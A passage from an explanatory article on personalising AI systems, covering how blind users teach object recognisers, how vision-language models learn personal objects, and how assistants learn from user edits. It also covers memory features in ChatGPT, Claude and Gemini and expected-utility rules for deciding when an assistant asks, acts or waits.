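Fifteen people who are blind or have low vision used the app in their own surroundings. They taught it 58 objects in 37 categories, including a braille stylus, pliers and two guide dogs. Teaching an object took 2.4 minutes on average, falling to about one minute once a person had taught three or four.

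Participants made 116 searches with the app. Morrison and colleagues excluded 30 of these because of technical errors, such as a failed start or a covered camera. In 71 of the remaining 86 searches (83%), participants found the object and reported that the app had helped at least somewhat. Counting the excluded searches as failures would lower the rate to 61%, which is closer to what a user would experience.

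The recordings of the searches give a stricter measure: the app correctly located the object 72.4% of the time when it was in view and within 4 metres. It missed a white earbud on a white tile and mistook a piece of white fluff for a charger. This figure can be consistent with the earlier one because a person who keeps moving gives the app many chances to locate the object.

Using 158 objects from ORBIT, Morrison and colleagues varied the share of teaching frames that were both blurred and badly framed. Surprisingly, accuracy was lowest, at 90.5%, when none of the frames had these flaws. It rose to 96.0% with a fifth of the frames flawed, peaked at 97.0% with four fifths flawed, and was 96.8% when all were flawed. Their explanation is that pictures taken during a search are also blurred and badly framed, so flawed teaching frames resemble them more closely. Most of the gain came from the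 first fifth, which suggests that it matters most to include at least some realistic frames.

Accuracy peaked at 10 to 20 frames per video, and using more than 20 reduced it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Beyond 20 frames, the embeddings within each class became more scattered, and the prototypes of different classes moved closer together. Morrison and colleagues suspect that the extra frames added more noise than information. Some of their young designers had tried to improve recognition by giving more examples, so the app fixes the number of videos at four.

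This app would have had difficulty with Marta's grinder. In early tests, the model made wrong predictions with very high confidence when it had to distinguish similar objects, such as a red and a green marker pen. Morrison and colleagues therefore encouraged people to teach it objects that look quite different from each other.

### Taught objects in vision-language models

Since then, much of the research has moved to vision-language models. These can already recognise many objects, and once taught a new one, they can answer questions about it as well as recognise it.

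They still need teaching, despite their general knowledge. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models on ORBIT's videos without teaching them anything first. The models named 52% to 70% of everyday objects correctly, but only 21% to 44% of assistive ones, such as Braille displays. Stronger models would probably do better, but no model can identify which of the keys on a table are Marta's from general knowledge alone.

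Seifi, Gardier and colleagues (2026), in *Ego*, divide the ways of teaching such a model into three groups:

- **Training for each object.** The system learns a small add-on for every new object, such as a short run of numbers that the model reads as if they were words in the prompt. This takes time and computation whenever the user adds something.
- **Training in advance.** The developer trains the model, or a component attached to it, to use reference photographs in general. The user then only supplies the photographs.
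- **No training.** The system stores photographs, descriptions or embeddings of the object and gives them to a frozen model along with each question.

*Personalize Your Large Vision-language Models With In-context Prompt Tuning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a component in advance, but the component still averages what it extracts from several photographs of an object before turning the result into a prompt. The method also computes the difference between two photographs of the same object, which should mostly reflect the background and lighting, and the training discourages prompts that contain such differences. This might help with a model that has learned Marta's wall tiles along with her kettle.

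*Ego* needs no training and handles the background differently. The model first describes the object in a few keywords. The system then keeps only the pieces of the photograph's embedding that the model attended to most while producing those keywords.

If the main model stays frozen, new objects can't overwrite old ones in its weights. *Gate-and-Merge* (2026) also keeps the learned add-ons separate, by learning each object on its own and activating only the add-ons relevant to a given question.

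The simplest approach is to put the photographs in the prompt, but this worked poorly with the models of early 2025. *MMPB* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced people, animals, objects and characters to 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and asked questions about them. On average, the models answered 57.8% correctly when the introduction was photographs and 63.8% when it was a sentence of text. After ten turns of unrelated conversation, these figures fell to 52.6% and 57.9%. Humans scored 92.1%. The questions also covered people's likes and dislikes, and some commercial models lost points by declining to identify people, so these averages understate how well the models recognise objects.

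On recognition alone, six of the models scored 73.3% with five photographs and 77.1% with a one-sentence description. But when the picture showed a different animal of the same species, models that had only a description did much worse, while those with photographs still did well. A description like "a brown beagle with a white chest" fits many beagles, so Marta should still photograph her grinder.

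### Telling similar objects apart

A description can help more if it states how one object differs from another. *ReCoG* (Yu and Kweon, 2026) starts with one photograph per object and a frozen model. The model writes down what distinguishes each pair of taught objects. For Marta, it might write that the grinder has a crank on top and the pepper mill has a knob. For a new photograph, the system picks the few taught objects with the most similar embeddings. The model then compares these candidates two at a time, using the stored differences for each pair, and the system chooses the object that wins the most comparisons.

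Yu and Kweon tested this on 20 species of mostly black birds, which are easy to confuse. They also varied the model's input and how it compared the candidates. The figures are the shares of photographs whose species the model named correctly.

| Text that the model reads | Judging each candidate alone | Comparing candidates in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A separate description of each species | 63.8% | 41.8% |
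| The differences between species | 74.0% | 86.3% |

Comparing in pairs made the results much worse when the model had only separate descriptions, probably because both descriptions fitted the bird. Pairwise comparison helped once the text stated a difference between the two. The model still reached 85.0% with differences described for only the closest lookalikes, which took 26 comparisons instead of 190.

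On a more ordinary collection of 329 personal objects and other concepts, ReCoG named 97.7% correctly from one photograph each. Large sets of lookalikes remain difficult. With all 200 species in the bird collection, a version of the method that uses fewer resources named 56.2% correctly, compared with 48.6% for the best earlier method in the test.

ReCoG always returns one of the taught objects, so it still has the problem of the stapler at (9, 9). Yu and Kweon report that when a photograph didn't show a particular object, ReCoG correctly avoided naming that object 99.9% of the time. However, those photographs all showed other taught objects. A system that picks one of 20 names at random would avoid any particular wrong name 95% of the time, so a high score on this measure doesn't mean the system can recognise an untaught object as unknown.

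Other evidence suggests that vision-language models handle absent objects badly, in ways that depend on the question. Karamolegkou and colleagues asked models questions such as "What does this parcel say?" about videos with no parcel in them. The models responded correctly, for example by saying that the video didn't contain the answer, only 8% to 18% of the time. Telling them to admit uncertainty helped a little, but made some refuse questions they could have answered. When Kim and colleagues asked directly whether a taught object was in the picture, the models more often denied an object that was there than claimed one that wasn't. For Marta, "Is my grinder on the table?" may therefore be a safer question than "Where on the table is my grinder?", although she should expect some false denials. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026.

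### Starting from words

Some classes have no single object to photograph. For example, a person may want to find pictures of healthy dishes, but a few photos of salads won't show the boundary between healthy and unhealthy dishes. *Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) lets the user first describe the class in words and then refine it with examples.

In their running example, a user wants a classifier for "gourmet tuna". The user enters phrases for things that belong in the class, such as "seared tuna", and things that don't, such as "canned tuna". A pretrained network places text and images in the same embedding space, so the system can look up the images closest to each phrase. The user marks 100 of these images as belonging or not. The system trains a small network on these labels, with the frozen embeddings as input. It then uses uncertainty sampling to pick another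 100 from 10 million unlabelled images for the user to label. Five such rounds bring the total to 600 labels, and the whole process takes about 24 minutes.

The negative phrases partly solve the rejection problem. This classifier gives a yes-or-no output, and its training includes images that are close to the class but outside it, whereas a prototype is built only from examples of the class. The classifier can still be wrong about kinds of images that were not among its examples.

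Fourteen volunteers each built one classifier. Stretcu and colleagues compared these with a classifier that used only the name of the class and no labels. They scored each classifier on how well it ranked images that belonged to the class above images that didn't. After about five minutes of the volunteer's time, the taught classifier was at least 3% better, and after 24 minutes it was 16% better. With one of the two pretrained networks, though, the classifier trained on the first 100 labels was worse than the one that used only the name.

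The user's own labels mattered most for classes that were hard to define by name. On the harder half of the classes, 600 labels from the user produced a better classifier than 3,000 labels from paid workers, even though the workers had the user's written instructions. The user also decided what counted as correct in the test, which favours the user's labels. That seems fair for a personal class, because the classifier should learn the user's judgement. One volunteer counted only stop signs in real traffic and excluded drawings and posters.

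This speed depends on good eyesight. The volunteers needed 1.7 seconds to judge an image, and Marta can't scan 600 pictures at that rate. She could more easily supply the phrases and a few photographs of her own.

### Teaching a sound

Prototypical networks can also work with data other than pictures. If the extractor turns short recordings into embeddings, for example, a deaf person can teach a phone to recognise their own doorbell. The phone averages the embeddings of a few recordings to form a prototype, then vibrates when a new sound's embedding is close enough to it.

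Researchers have built personal sound recognisers for people who are deaf or hard of hearing. Morrison and colleagues cite one such project as further evidence that teaching examples should resemble what the system will meet in use. For a doorbell, this means recording it from the rooms where the phone will usually be, with the television on as well as off. A deaf user may be unable to hear whether a recording is mostly doorbell or television, just as a blind user may be unable to see whether the keys were in the frame, so the app has to check the recording for them.

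Rejection matters even more for sound, because the phone listens all day and nearly every sound it picks up is one it wasn't taught to recognise. An app that checks one recording per second makes 86,400 decisions a day. If it wrongly accepts one in a thousand, it will give its owner about 86 false alerts a day.

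## Correcting outputs, and where the correction is stored

Teaching a system a new class lets it name something it couldn't recognise before. More often, the system already produces an answer and the user corrects it. Suppose Marta also uses an assistant that summarises her letters. It summarises one from the council as "The council has announced that it will repair Mill Road on Tuesday". Marta changes this to "Council will repair Road on Thursday" and sends it to a neighbour.

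Marta's rewrite mixes three kinds of change. She cut "The" and "has announced that it" because she listens to her messages and likes them short, which is a lasting preference. She changed the day because the letter says Thursday, a fact about this letter. She deleted "Mill" by accident. The assistant should remember the preference, ignore the accident and use the corrected day only if the same repair comes up again. But it receives only the two versions of the sentence, which don't show why she made each change. It's also unclear how far the preference extends, since Marta may want every summary this short or only the ones she forwards.

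*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes edits as implicit feedback that can be interpreted in several ways. The absence of an edit is also ambiguous. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) points out that a user may leave a summary alone because it is good or because fixing it is too much effort.

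The system could store Marta's correction in a rule applied on top of the model, in text it adds to later prompts, in the model's weights, or in a log of edits for later fine-tuning. The choice affects how far the correction spreads, including any mistakes in it, and whether she can undo it.

### A rule laid over the model

*User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes a rule overlay, a layer of user-edited rules that changes a classifier's decisions without changing the classifier. In the paper's example, a lender lowers its minimum age for a loan.

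The method needs a decision between fixed classes, so suppose Marta's assistant contains a small classifier that chooses between a short and a full summary, based on features such as the document's length and its sender. An explainer approximates the classifier with if-then rules and shows Marta one of them: if the document has more than 1,000 words, make the summary short. She changes 1,000 to 300. The overlay stores the original rule, her version, and a transformation that moves an input across the gap between the two. When a letter of 500 words arrives, the following happens:

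1. The classifier chooses a full summary.
2. The overlay finds that the letter meets Marta's rule but not the original one.
3. It changes the recorded length to 1,001 words and runs the classifier again.
4. If the classifier now chooses a short summary, Marta gets one. If it still chooses a full summary, something other than length must have settled the matter, perhaps that the letter came from her doctor, and the summary stays full.

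Daly and colleagues call a constraint soft when the classifier's other criteria can still override the user's rule. With a hard constraint, the overlay applies the user's decision whenever the rule fits, without running the classifier a second time. Hard constraints suit legal requirements better than personal preferences.

Marta's rule affects only documents of 301 to 1,000 words. Deleting it restores the old behaviour exactly, because the classifier never changed. Expressing the correction as a rule is the hard part. Marta can state a rule about length but would struggle to state one about tone, and the overlay works only with features that a person can understand. Rules can also contradict each other. Daly and colleagues assumed that theirs didn't, but note that a real system would need to show users which earlier rules a new one affects. If the developer retrains the classifier, the explainer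 may stop producing the rule that Marta edited, so the overlay has to check her stored corrections against new inputs even when no current explanation matches them.

Daly and colleagues tested the overlay on four standard datasets with simulated users. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on only 2% of the data and compared the overlay with active learning, which retrained the classifier after every ten new labels. Soft constraints soon fell behind active learning, because the classifier was too poor for small changes to its inputs to help. Hard constraints quickly overtook active learning. However, the simulated users took their rules from an algorithm that had learned them from the whole dataset, including the test examples, so these rules contained much more information than a rule from Marta would.

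### Text that the assistant retrieves later

For a free-form summary, a sentence such as "prefers short summaries of letters" is a more natural record than a rule over fixed features. Gao and colleagues study how an assistant can write such sentences itself, by watching what the user edits. Their framework, PRELUDE, assumes that a hidden preference drives the edits and that an assistant which guessed it correctly would leave the user little to fix. The aim is to minimise the total cost of edits over T rounds:

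Σ Δ(yₜ, yₜ′)

Here yₜ is the assistant's text in round t, yₜ′ is the user's version, and Δ is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Marta's rewrite has an edit distance of 7 if we count words and ignore capitals, with six deletions and one substitution. Gao and colleagues instead count tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. Five of the seven changes express her taste. The wrong day could have sent a neighbour out on the wrong morning, but correcting it adds only 1, the same as correcting the slip, because edit distance measures the amount of editing and not how much an error matters.

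CIPHER, the algorithm that Gao and colleagues built on this framework, does the following in each round:

1. It turns the new document into an embedding and finds the k most similar past documents, each with a stored description of the user's preference.
2. If k is more than 1, a language model merges those descriptions into one.
3. The assistant writes its text with the merged description in the prompt.
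4. The user edits the text, and CIPHER computes the edit distance.
5. If the distance is above a small threshold, the language model writes a new description that best explains the edit. If it is at or below the threshold, CIPHER keeps the description it has just used, since a model asked to explain almost no edits would wrongly report that the user has no preference.
6. CIPHER stores the description with the document's embedding.

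After Marta's rewrite, the system might store "brief, no introductory phrases" next to the council letter in the sixth step. It would probably retrieve that note for a letter from the water company, but probably not for a recipe.

Gao and colleagues used GPT-4 both as the assistant and as the simulated user, who had a different hidden preference for each kind of document. Over 200 rounds, CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. An assistant that received the true preference each time reduced it by 86% and 94%, so CIPHER missed much of what the simulated user wanted from summaries.

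Limiting each description to similar documents mattered a great deal, because applying a correction too widely can be worse than ignoring it. Two other methods inferred a single preference from the edits and applied it to every document. For summaries, their edit distances were 20% and 35% higher than with no learning.

### When real people do the editing

Simulated users may make this kind of learning look easier than it is. Gröner and Chiou ran a simplified version of the PRELUDE experiment with GPT-4o, first with simulated users and then with 30 people. Each person edited ten summaries for an assigned audience, either children watching television or busy managers. One version of the assistant did not learn from the edits, another was given the user's five latest edits, and a third kept a running list of inferred preferences.

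With simulated users, both learning versions beat the plain one after a single edit. With people, the version given past edits brought no significant improvement over the ten summaries. The running list did bring a significant improvement, but the eight people who used it seemed to cut sentences and reword little, and some showed signs of fatigue. Gröner and Chiou therefore distrust that gain and conclude that neither method helped. Simulated users rewrote the text more thoroughly and consistently than people did, which gave the assistant more to learn from.

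One preference the model inferred in this study shows how saved text can fail. The model correctly recorded that the user had "shortened the summary significantly", but it didn't record how long either version was, and later summaries came out no shorter. For Marta's assistant, a note saying "at most eight words" would have been more useful than one saying "shorter".

The study is weak evidence about CIPHER itself, because Gröner and Chiou left out the retrieval of similar documents and only 30 of their 76 recruits remained after dropouts and exclusions. But most research on learning from edits has measured gains only with simulated users, and the study gives good reason to doubt those gains.

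### Corrections in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

The main commercial assistants also store personal corrections as text or in past chats, so a user can put a correction into words instead of leaving the assistant to infer it from a rewrite. Marta could write "Keep summaries of letters to one short sentence", though that instruction doesn't cover the day or the missing "Mill".

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a user can correct the memory summary, an overview of what ChatGPT may use to personalise its responses, by typing a correction or by highlighting a passage and correcting it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the information less but doesn't delete its source. To remove a saved memory completely, the user has to delete the memory, the chat where they first shared the information, and any copies in files or connected apps. The user might not know about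 all of these, because the summary leaves out some details and the list of sources below a response may not show everything that shaped it.

Claude saves memories as separate topics while the user chats. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that users can read, edit or delete each topic, and that a fix applies to every later conversation. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) dates this control to 25 August 2026. Deleting a conversation doesn't delete the memories that Claude saved from it. Users can limit where a correction applies by giving a project its own memory, or by turning memory off for one chat before sending the first message. Marta could use a project for council letters if she wanted short summaries only for those.

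Gemini users can add information in the settings or ask the assistant to remember it, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Finding an old correction may be harder. Android Authority reports that an activity log has largely replaced the list of memories, so users often delete whole chats they suspect of causing a problem. It recommends asking Gemini to forget the specific detail instead. Google also has a help page on viewing and managing a memory summary, so the controls may depend on which version a user has.

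Storing a correction doesn't guarantee that the assistant will follow it. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites OpenAI's own figures, in which its 2026 memory system raised factual recall from 67.9% to 82.8% and adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. ChatGPT therefore appears to be better at recalling what a user has told it than at acting on it.

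### An edit to the weights

Saved text only works while it is in the prompt, and its influence can fade in a long conversation. Model editing changes a small part of a model's weights so that it answers particular questions differently, with no reminder in the prompt. In *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2025) apply this to personal preferences and call their method Personalization Editing.

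A preference can be written as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and answer, and the edit replaces the answer o with the user's answer o*. Marta's triple might be (letter summaries, preferred length, one short sentence). The edited model f* should give the new answer to every question about the preference and match the original model f on every other input x, so that f*(x) = f(x).

One editing technique they tested, ROME, adds a simple term to a single weight matrix W:

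W′ = W + uvᵀ

Here u and v are lists of numbers. If the layer receives a vector k, the new term adds u(v·k) to its output. The effect is large when k points in a similar direction to v, and zero when the two are perpendicular. Ideally, v·k is large only for inputs about Marta's letters, and adding u makes the model more likely to write a short summary.

Edits that store preferences can be too narrow. ROME worked well on direct questions such as "What's my hobby?", but failed when the question used other words or only implied the hobby, as in "What should I do this weekend?" Personalization Editing therefore edits the model with several phrasings of the subject and the answer, such as "hobby" and "pastime" or "cycling" and "biking". Three phrasings gave most of the benefit.

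Huang and colleagues also tested how long a preference lasts. They inserted unrelated conversation before a question that the preference was relevant to, and a language model judged whether the answer showed any awareness of it. When the preference was only in the prompt, fewer than 20% of answers showed awareness of it by the eighth turn. The edited models still acknowledged it at a high rate after ten turns.

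This comparison is weaker evidence against saved text than it looks, because the prompted models saw the preference only once, before the unrelated conversation. An assistant with a memory feature can put the preference back into the prompt whenever it is relevant. Huang and colleagues didn't test such a system. They considered their dataset too small to test retrieval meaningfully, and they cited earlier work in which retrieval also weakened over long conversations. They also tested fairly small open models, so the 20% figure may not apply to the leading assistants of late 2026.

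In *PERSONAEDIT*, Huang, Chen and Yen (2026) provide a better comparison, using real people's opinions. They edited a separate copy of the open model Llama 3.1 8B for each of 30 people, who had each answered hundreds of survey questions on social and political topics. They used 200 of each person's answers for the editing, then measured how often the model chose that person's actual answer to other questions. Some prompts also contained the person's demographic details and their three most relevant earlier answers.

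| Model | Question only | With personal details and earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unedited | 33.4% | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, edited | 44.7% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4, unedited | 37.6% | 51.5% |

Editing the weights and adding text to the prompt each raised Llama's accuracy by almost the same amount, and combining them helped a little more. But a stronger model with only the added text did better than either. For someone who can choose their assistant, using a better model with saved text looks more worthwhile than editing a weaker one.

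The edits also spread in ways that would be hard to explain to a user. In a separate test with ten people, Huang, Chen and Yen edited the model with 120 answers on a single topic. Accuracy on those same questions rose by about 50 percentage points. On other questions about the same topic, it rose by an average of only 1.6 points. Three people's models improved, four got worse and three didn't change. On unrelated topics, accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 points, and nine of the ten models improved. If Marta's correction were in the weights, she couldn't assume that it would affect similar summaries more than unrelated ones.

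She would also find the edit difficult to inspect or undo. In principle, the system could store uvᵀ and subtract it from the matrix later. But the system would have calculated any later edits for a model that already contained this one, so removing it might disturb them. PersonaEdit leaves rollback and interference between repeated edits to later research. Personalization Editing barely changed scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, but those tests measured the effect of individual edits, not of the hundreds that one person might make over several years.

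### Fine-tuning on a log of edits

A developer can instead collect many edits in a log and fine-tune the model on all of them. Each entry contains a document x, the assistant's text y and the user's version y′. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) show in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that the same entry can be used for three kinds of training, depending on how the developer interprets it.

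The simplest method is to treat the user's version, y′, as a target to imitate. Training then makes y′ more probable by maximising the average of log π(y′|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes y for document x. For Marta's entry, this trains the model to write "Council will repair Road on Thursday", including the slip.

The edit can also express a preference between two texts, which assumes only that y′ is better than y. Misra and colleagues use a method called direct preference optimisation, which maximises the average of

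log σ(β log[π(y′|x)/π₀(y′|x)] − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)])

Here π₀ is the original model, σ is the S-shaped function used in PassCal, and β is a setting that scales the comparison. The value rises when training makes y′ more probable, relative to y, than it was under the original model. Marta's version can be the better of the two even if it lacks "Mill".

In the last reading, the edit distance is a quantity to reduce. The developer trains a second model to predict how much editing a text will need, then trains the assistant to write texts that this model predicts will need little. From Marta's entry, the second model learns that the assistant's sentence needed seven changes, but not which ones.

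### What the theory predicts

Misra and colleagues prove how well each kind of training can work under certain assumptions. With imitation, the result depends on how thoroughly people edit. Suppose that a user has at least a probability γ of turning any draft into the ideal text. Then

distance(edited texts, ideal) ≤ (1 − γ) × distance(drafts, ideal)

where the distance is between probability distributions and runs from 0 to 1. If the drafts are 0.8 from the ideal and γ is 0.75, the edited texts are at most 0.2 away. If γ is only 0.1, they may still be 0.72 away. A model that imitates half-finished edits learns to write half-finished texts, and a larger log doesn't solve this.

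The result for preferences has no such limit. Even a small improvement shows which text is better, so a large enough log can bring the model as close to the ideal as the developer wants, provided the log covers a wide enough variety of texts. Reducing the predicted cost takes relatively few examples when the cost follows a simple pattern and the original model already writes good texts often enough.

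The results for imitation and preferences also assume that people's edits tend to improve the text. More exactly, the chance of changing y to y′, divided by the chance of changing y′ back to y, must equal the probability of y′ divided by the probability of y under the ideal model. Users may sometimes delete "Mill" by mistake, as long as they restore a missing "Mill" more often, in that proportion. Real editing is unlikely to follow this equation exactly, but the equation seems a reasonable description of people who edit with some care.

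### Thorough and partial editors

To test the predictions, Misra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 edited summaries and, separately, on 10,000 edited emails. A larger language model played the user. In some logs, this simulated user corrected everything that went against its hidden preferences, while in others it fixed only some of the problems each time. The user in the tests always corrected everything.

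The results below are edit distances divided by the length of the assistant's text, so lower is better, and 0.5 means about one change for every two words.

| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
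| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation worked much better for summaries when the log contained thorough edits, and partial edits produced almost no improvement. Preference training worked better with partial edits, but thorough edits made its summaries worse than those from no training, which the theory doesn't explain. The models trained on preferences also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and Misra and colleagues had to trim the repetitions before scoring.

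Training on both at once gave by far the best summaries but hardly helped with emails when the edits were partial. The method in the last row of the table keeps all three trained models and picks one for each new document, favouring those that have needed the least editing so far while still occasionally trying the others. It had the smallest worst-case gap to the best method, but the difference between its 0.159 and the 0.161 for training on both at once is too small to matter. Misra and colleagues didn't run the cost method because it was difficult to implement, so its advantages remain theoretical. They also left tests with real users to later research.

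A log of this size makes more sense for a company than for one person. At five edits a day, Marta would need about five and a half years to produce 10,000. Gao and colleagues add that fine-tuning a separate model for every user is expensive and may invalidate the developer's pre-release safety tests. Pooling many people's edits avoids both problems but teaches the model their shared tastes, which may not include Marta's. Undoing one edit is also harder than with any other kind of storage, because fine-tuning blends its effect with those of thousands of others. The developer would have to return to an earlier version of the model or retrain it without that edit.

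Large logs do help when edits are ambiguous. A preference for short sentences recurs across letters, while slips and corrected dates vary, so training on thousands of edits should pick up the preference more strongly than the one-off changes. An assistant that has seen only one of Marta's rewrites has to guess what she meant or ask her.

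## Deciding when the system should ask, act or wait

After Marta shortens one summary of a letter, her assistant can start shortening all such summaries, ask her whether she wants that, or wait to see whether she shortens the next one too. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz shows how a system can choose between such options by comparing their expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

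Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and drafted an appointment.

### Where the thresholds come from

Let p be the probability that Marta wants short summaries from now on. The values below are made up, but the calculation is Horvitz's.

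| Option | Value if she wants the change | Value if she doesn't | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +1 | −1 | p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 |
| Ask | +0.6 | −0.1 | 0.6p − 0.1(1 − p) = 0.7p − 0.1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Marta wants the change, acting is better than asking because she doesn't have to answer a question first. If she doesn't want it, asking does much less harm than making the change.

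Asking is better than waiting when 0.7p − 0.1 > 0, which means p is above 1/7, or about 0.14. Acting is better than asking when 2p − 1 > 0.7p − 0.1, which means p is above 0.9/1.3, or about 0.69. The assistant should therefore wait when p is below 0.14, ask when it is between 0.14 and 0.69, and act when it is above 0.69. If p is 0.5 after one rewrite, asking is worth 0.25, while acting and waiting are worth nothing. If Marta shortens the next summary too and p rises to 0.8, acting is worth 0.60 and asking 0.46.

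Plotted against p, each option is a straight line, and the system picks the option whose line is highest at the current value of p. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends this rule to any number of options and doesn't assume that they form a scale from less to more automation.

The thresholds depend on the situation. If Marta is cooking and any question carries an extra penalty of c for her, asking is worth 0.7p − 0.1 − c, and the two thresholds become (0.1 + c)/0.7 and (0.9 − c)/1.3.

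| Situation | Wait below | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| A question costs 0.1 more | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| A question costs 0.25 more | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| An unwanted change costs 2 instead of 1 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Missing a wanted change costs 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| An unwanted change costs only 0.1, because she can easily undo it | 0.09 | 0.09 |

When interrupting the user carries a higher penalty, the assistant should ask less often. It waits in some cases where it would have asked, and in others it acts on weaker evidence. With an extra penalty of 0.25, asking is never the best option. But Horvitz points out that a busy person may also suffer more from an unwanted action, and this raises the threshold for acting.

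LookOut's users could set the values or the two thresholds themselves. The program also timed its offers of help. Horvitz found that people wanted more time with a longer message before accepting help, and LookOut could learn this delay from an individual user's habits. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it after a wait that depended partly on the probability that they wanted help.

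### Acting first and taking a correction

The situation in the last row of the table is common. If Marta can undo a change with one word, the assistant has little reason to ask first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that compares asking with acting and then being corrected. When simulated users could correct its answers to ambiguous questions, REVOIR often calculated that asking first brought no benefit.

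When REVOIR planned household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the simulated users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did better than an assistant that always asked.

This reasoning depends on the user noticing the mistake. Marta will notice a summary that is too short, but if her app wrongly stops warning her about bags on the stairs, she may not find out until she trips over one. The app should ask before making a change like that, even when it is fairly confident.

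In Horvitz's account, the designer chooses the value of asking. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model instead estimates this value from what the assistant would do after each possible answer. The value of information is the expected value of the best action after the answer, minus the value of the best action now. The assistant asks only if this difference exceeds the penalty for asking.

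With Marta's values for acting and waiting, a truthful "yes" leads to an action worth 1 and a "no" leads to waiting, worth 0, so the expected value after the answer is p. Without asking, the better choice is worth 2p − 1 or 0, whichever is larger. The question is therefore worth p when p is below 0.5 and 1 − p when it is above. If the burden of asking is 0.2, the assistant should ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. If ten times as much is at stake and the burden stays the same, the range widens to between 0.02 and 0.98.

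A fixed confidence threshold does not account for the stakes. Dong and colleagues compared their method with fixed thresholds in a guessing game where naming the right animal earned 1 point and the right medical diagnosis earned 10. In one setting, their method scored 14.14, while the best threshold scored 11.49. Across their four kinds of task, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

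### Choosing the question

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, apply uncertainty sampling to questions by picking the one whose answer has the highest entropy, a measure of unpredictability:

H(v) = −Σ P(v) log₂ P(v)

The sum runs over the possible answers v. A question with two equally likely answers has an entropy of 1 bit, and one whose answer is certain has 0.

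Expected information gain instead measures how much the answer would reveal about a hidden trait z that affects many of the person's preferences:

I(v; z) = H(z) − Σ P(v) H(z | v)

Suppose that half of all users listen to their summaries and half read them. Of the listeners, 90% want one-sentence summaries, compared with 10% of the readers. Users are also evenly split on whether dates should come first, regardless of whether they listen or read. Both questions have an entropy of 1 bit, so uncertainty sampling rates them equally. But the question about length provides 0.53 bits of information about whether a user listens or reads, while the one about dates provides none. An answer about length therefore also helps to predict other preferences common among listeners.

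Even a large information gain may be useless if it doesn't affect what the system does. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests this with planning problems in which a solver can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision. A good assistant asks only for the few facts that matter to that decision.

### Questions a person can't answer

The most informative question may be one that the person can't answer. Marta's app might be least sure about a blurred photograph of a white powder, and would learn a lot if she said whether it was salt or sugar. But she has low vision and can't tell from the photograph either. If a person can answer with probability a, and a failure to answer reveals nothing, the expected gain is a × I(v; z). A question worth 0.9 bits that a third of people can answer yields 0.3 bits on average, so an easier question worth 0.53 bits that nearly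 everyone can answer is a better choice. The app could ask Marta to photograph the label instead.

People can also be unable to answer because they have never put their judgement into words. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) describes Attrify, a system that turns a vague criterion for judging essays, such as originality, into a small program that scores them. Attrify estimates how many different meanings the user's description allows and asks questions until the description seems clear enough. In a study with 32 people, one participant got stuck on a question about something they didn't care about. Another, who could recognise a good essay but not define one, felt that Attrify kept asking how to tell that an essay was good.

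The description became vaguer from one answer to the next in 85 of 184 cases and clearer in 89, by the system's estimate. One person's description of strong reasoning was rated vaguer as they added requirements about evidence and sources. Twelve people preferred Attrify, 16 preferred an ordinary chatbot that proposed programs at every step, and four had no preference. People reported almost the same workload with both. The study gives little reason for a system to keep asking questions until everything is clear.

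Answers also vary in quality. In *Towards Teachable Conversational Agents*, Chhibber and Law (2021) had 60 crowdworkers teach a chatbot to sort news articles into four categories. The chatbot asked which words in the article were relevant, which were irrelevant, and which others described the category. Its score on a standard measure of classification started at about 20%. The best teachers raised it to about 70%, while the worst lowered it to about 10%. The number of words they taught did not explain the difference, but people who tested the chatbot more had better results.

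### Writing the description together

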